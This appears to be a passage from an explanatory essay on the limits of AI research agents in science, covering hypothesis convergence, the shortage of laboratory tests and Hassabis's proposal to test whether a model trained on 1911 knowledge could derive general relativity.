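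Their main example is the search for solid materials that could replace the liquid in lithium batteries. A computer can estimate how easily lithium ions move through a candidate, but it is harder to score whether a factory could make the material cheaply or whether it would react with the rest of the battery. An agent tends to improve whatever it can measure, and it takes someone who knows the field to see which property is limiting the material.

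Bisht and colleagues also argue that published papers are a poor education for a scientist because they leave out most failures. They cite a 2016 study by Paul Raccuglia and colleagues, who trained a model on unpublished failed reactions as well as successful ones. The model predicted the right conditions for making new crystals better than experienced chemists did. This shows that the missing failures matter, but it also suggests that laboratories could supply them by sharing their old notebooks. The model was data-driven and used no chain of reasoning.

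They also worry that agents will all propose the same ideas. Developers adjust language models towards answers that people approve of, which makes the answers less varied. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models from four providers for hypotheses in two scientific fields, and the models converged on similar ones. Laboratories that consult different agents may therefore test the same idea. Critic agents cannot fully correct this, they argue, because a critic only chooses among proposals that the base model has already made.

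Selection matters more than this last argument implies. If a base model produces the right hypothesis once in a hundred attempts on average, it has an 87 per cent chance of producing it at least once in 200. The system's success then depends almost entirely on whether the critics can recognise it. The argument holds only for ideas that the base model would almost never produce.

Bisht and colleagues think that the most important discoveries are often of that kind. In 1982 Dan Shechtman fired electrons at an alloy and saw a pattern with fivefold symmetry, which the accepted theory of crystals ruled out. He was right, and later won a Nobel Prize. Bisht and colleagues suggest that a model trained on the literature would have dismissed the pattern as an error. Perhaps it would have, but many chemists also dismissed it, and they were hostile to Shechtman for years. Taking an anomaly seriously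 is hard, and people may not be much better at it than machines.

### The shortage of tests

Google DeepMind, which builds agents, agrees with these critics about what now limits research. It calls agents "conjecture machines", which make ideas cheap while leaving the tests as slow and costly as before. Penadés's case shows the difference in scale, with two days for the hypothesis and far longer for the experiments. Simple arithmetic shows why more ideas may not help:

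confirmed discoveries = number of tests × share of tested hypotheses that are true

Suppose a laboratory can test 20 hypotheses a year and one hypothesis in ten is true. If it picks them at random, it can expect two discoveries a year, whether an agent has given it 100 hypotheses or 100,000. If the agent ranks them well enough that half of the top 20 are true, the laboratory can expect ten. Reasoning is therefore valuable in a laboratory science mainly because it helps researchers choose what to test, and an agent's judgement matters more than the number of its ideas.

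This also makes errors more damaging. Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead the Co-Scientist project, says that one invented claim on the tenth page of a proposal can invalidate the whole proposal, and that it may take an expert to find it. He would like agents to mark their uncertain claims, as AlphaFold marks the uncertain parts of a structure. Nobody has yet found a reliable way to do this for open-ended reasoning. Google DeepMind also sees a conflict between caution and originality, since an agent that avoids mistakes will tend to propose ideas that everyone already accepts.

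The company wants governments to pay for more laboratory time, automated laboratories and scientists' access to agents. It sells such agents, so it would benefit, but its advice about laboratories applies whichever agents people use. Google DeepMind has set up its own laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London. Bisht and colleagues suggest checking agents' ideas against scientific simulations during training, which would be quicker but would pass on any mistakes in the simulations.

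### General relativity from the knowledge of 1911

In most of these cases, people supplied the question. Yang and colleagues argue that agents are much weaker when progress requires changing the question or the concepts used to describe the problem. For example, a search over forces between planets will never produce the idea that gravity is the curvature of space and time.

Demis Hassabis has proposed training a system only on what was known in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915 (*'It's Soon'*, The Free Press Journal, October 2026). He offers this as a test of artificial general intelligence, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

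The date makes the machine's task easier. By 1911 Einstein had realised that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and had predicted that the Sun would bend passing starlight. Mathematicians had worked out how to describe curved spaces, and the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit was well known. The remaining steps were still very hard. Einstein needed help from the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, and the theory they published in 1913 was wrong. The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström produced a rival theory that was also wrong, though it was elegant and consistent with special relativity.

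Mercury separates these theories well. In the final version of Einstein's, the orbit turns on each circuit by an extra angle, in radians, of

6πGM / (c² a (1 − e²))

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, a is half the longest diameter of the orbit and e measures how far the orbit is from a circle. This comes to about a tenth of a second of arc, and Mercury completes 415 circuits in a century:

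| Theory | Extra turn per century (seconds of arc) |
|---|---|
| Newton | 0 |
| Nordström, 1913 | −7 |
| Einstein and Grossmann, 1913 | 18 |
| Einstein, 1915 | 43 |
| Measured | 43 |

A machine could read the measured value in the literature of 1911 and adjust a theory to fit it, so its theory should also have to predict something that nobody had measured. Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts that starlight grazing the Sun bends by 1.75 seconds of arc, about twice his 1911 estimate. Astronomers first tested this during an eclipse in 1919.

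#### Models trained on old texts

Several groups have trained language models only on old texts, though none is close to passing the test. Daniel Göttlich and colleagues built Ranke-4B, a family of models with cut-off dates from 1913 to 1946, mainly for historians. Each was trained on about 80 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of what DeepSeek's base model had. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained a larger model, talkie, on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Its sources contained no computer code, but talkie could sometimes write short programs after being shown a few examples. Given a function that encoded a message by shifting its letters, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus, which is a very small step but not one it could have memorised.

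Michael Hla came closest to Hassabis's idea with a small model trained on text from before 1900. He described the results of famous experiments to it and asked what they implied. It sometimes answered that light consists of definite quantities of energy, or that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. These are the right words, but the model was too small to develop them into a theory. Hla also chose the experiments knowing which ones had turned out to matter, and making that choice is a large part of the discovery.

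Keeping later knowledge out of the training data is also difficult. Old books come with modern introductions, and libraries record some dates wrongly. An early version of talkie contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933. A single page on curved space-time could ruin the 1911 test, and it would be hard to find among billions of others.

#### What success or failure would show

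If a system passed, and its designers could rule out leaks and hints, the result would refute the idea that a machine trained on existing text can only rearrange what people have already said. If the same model failed when it had to answer without written steps, the result would also show that explicit reasoning can produce a fundamental physical theory without new experiments. It would not show that agents can do without laboratories, because the crucial measurement of Mercury had already been published.

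The number of attempts would matter too. If a system wrote 10,000 theories of gravity and one was Einstein's, picking it out would be most of the achievement. The system would have to do this itself, using only what people knew in 1911.

Failure would be much harder to interpret. The surviving text from before 1911 may be too limited and too full of scanning errors to train a capable model, in which case the result would reflect the supply of old books more than the role of reasoning. Talkie's makers trained a second model of the same design on modern web pages, and it did better on most standard tests. A fair 1911 test would need a similar comparison to show whether the model could reason well enough about anything. It would also have to allow for how rare the human achievement was, since only one of the well over a thousand physicists in the world in 1911 found general relativity.

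Testing a model on a series of easier discoveries would reveal more than testing it on one that is nearly impossible. Researchers could take dozens of results published after the model's cut-off date, rank them from routine to revolutionary, and record which ones the model can reach. The Imperial team's question about phage tails would rank in the lower half, because the 2023 paper had supplied most of the premises.
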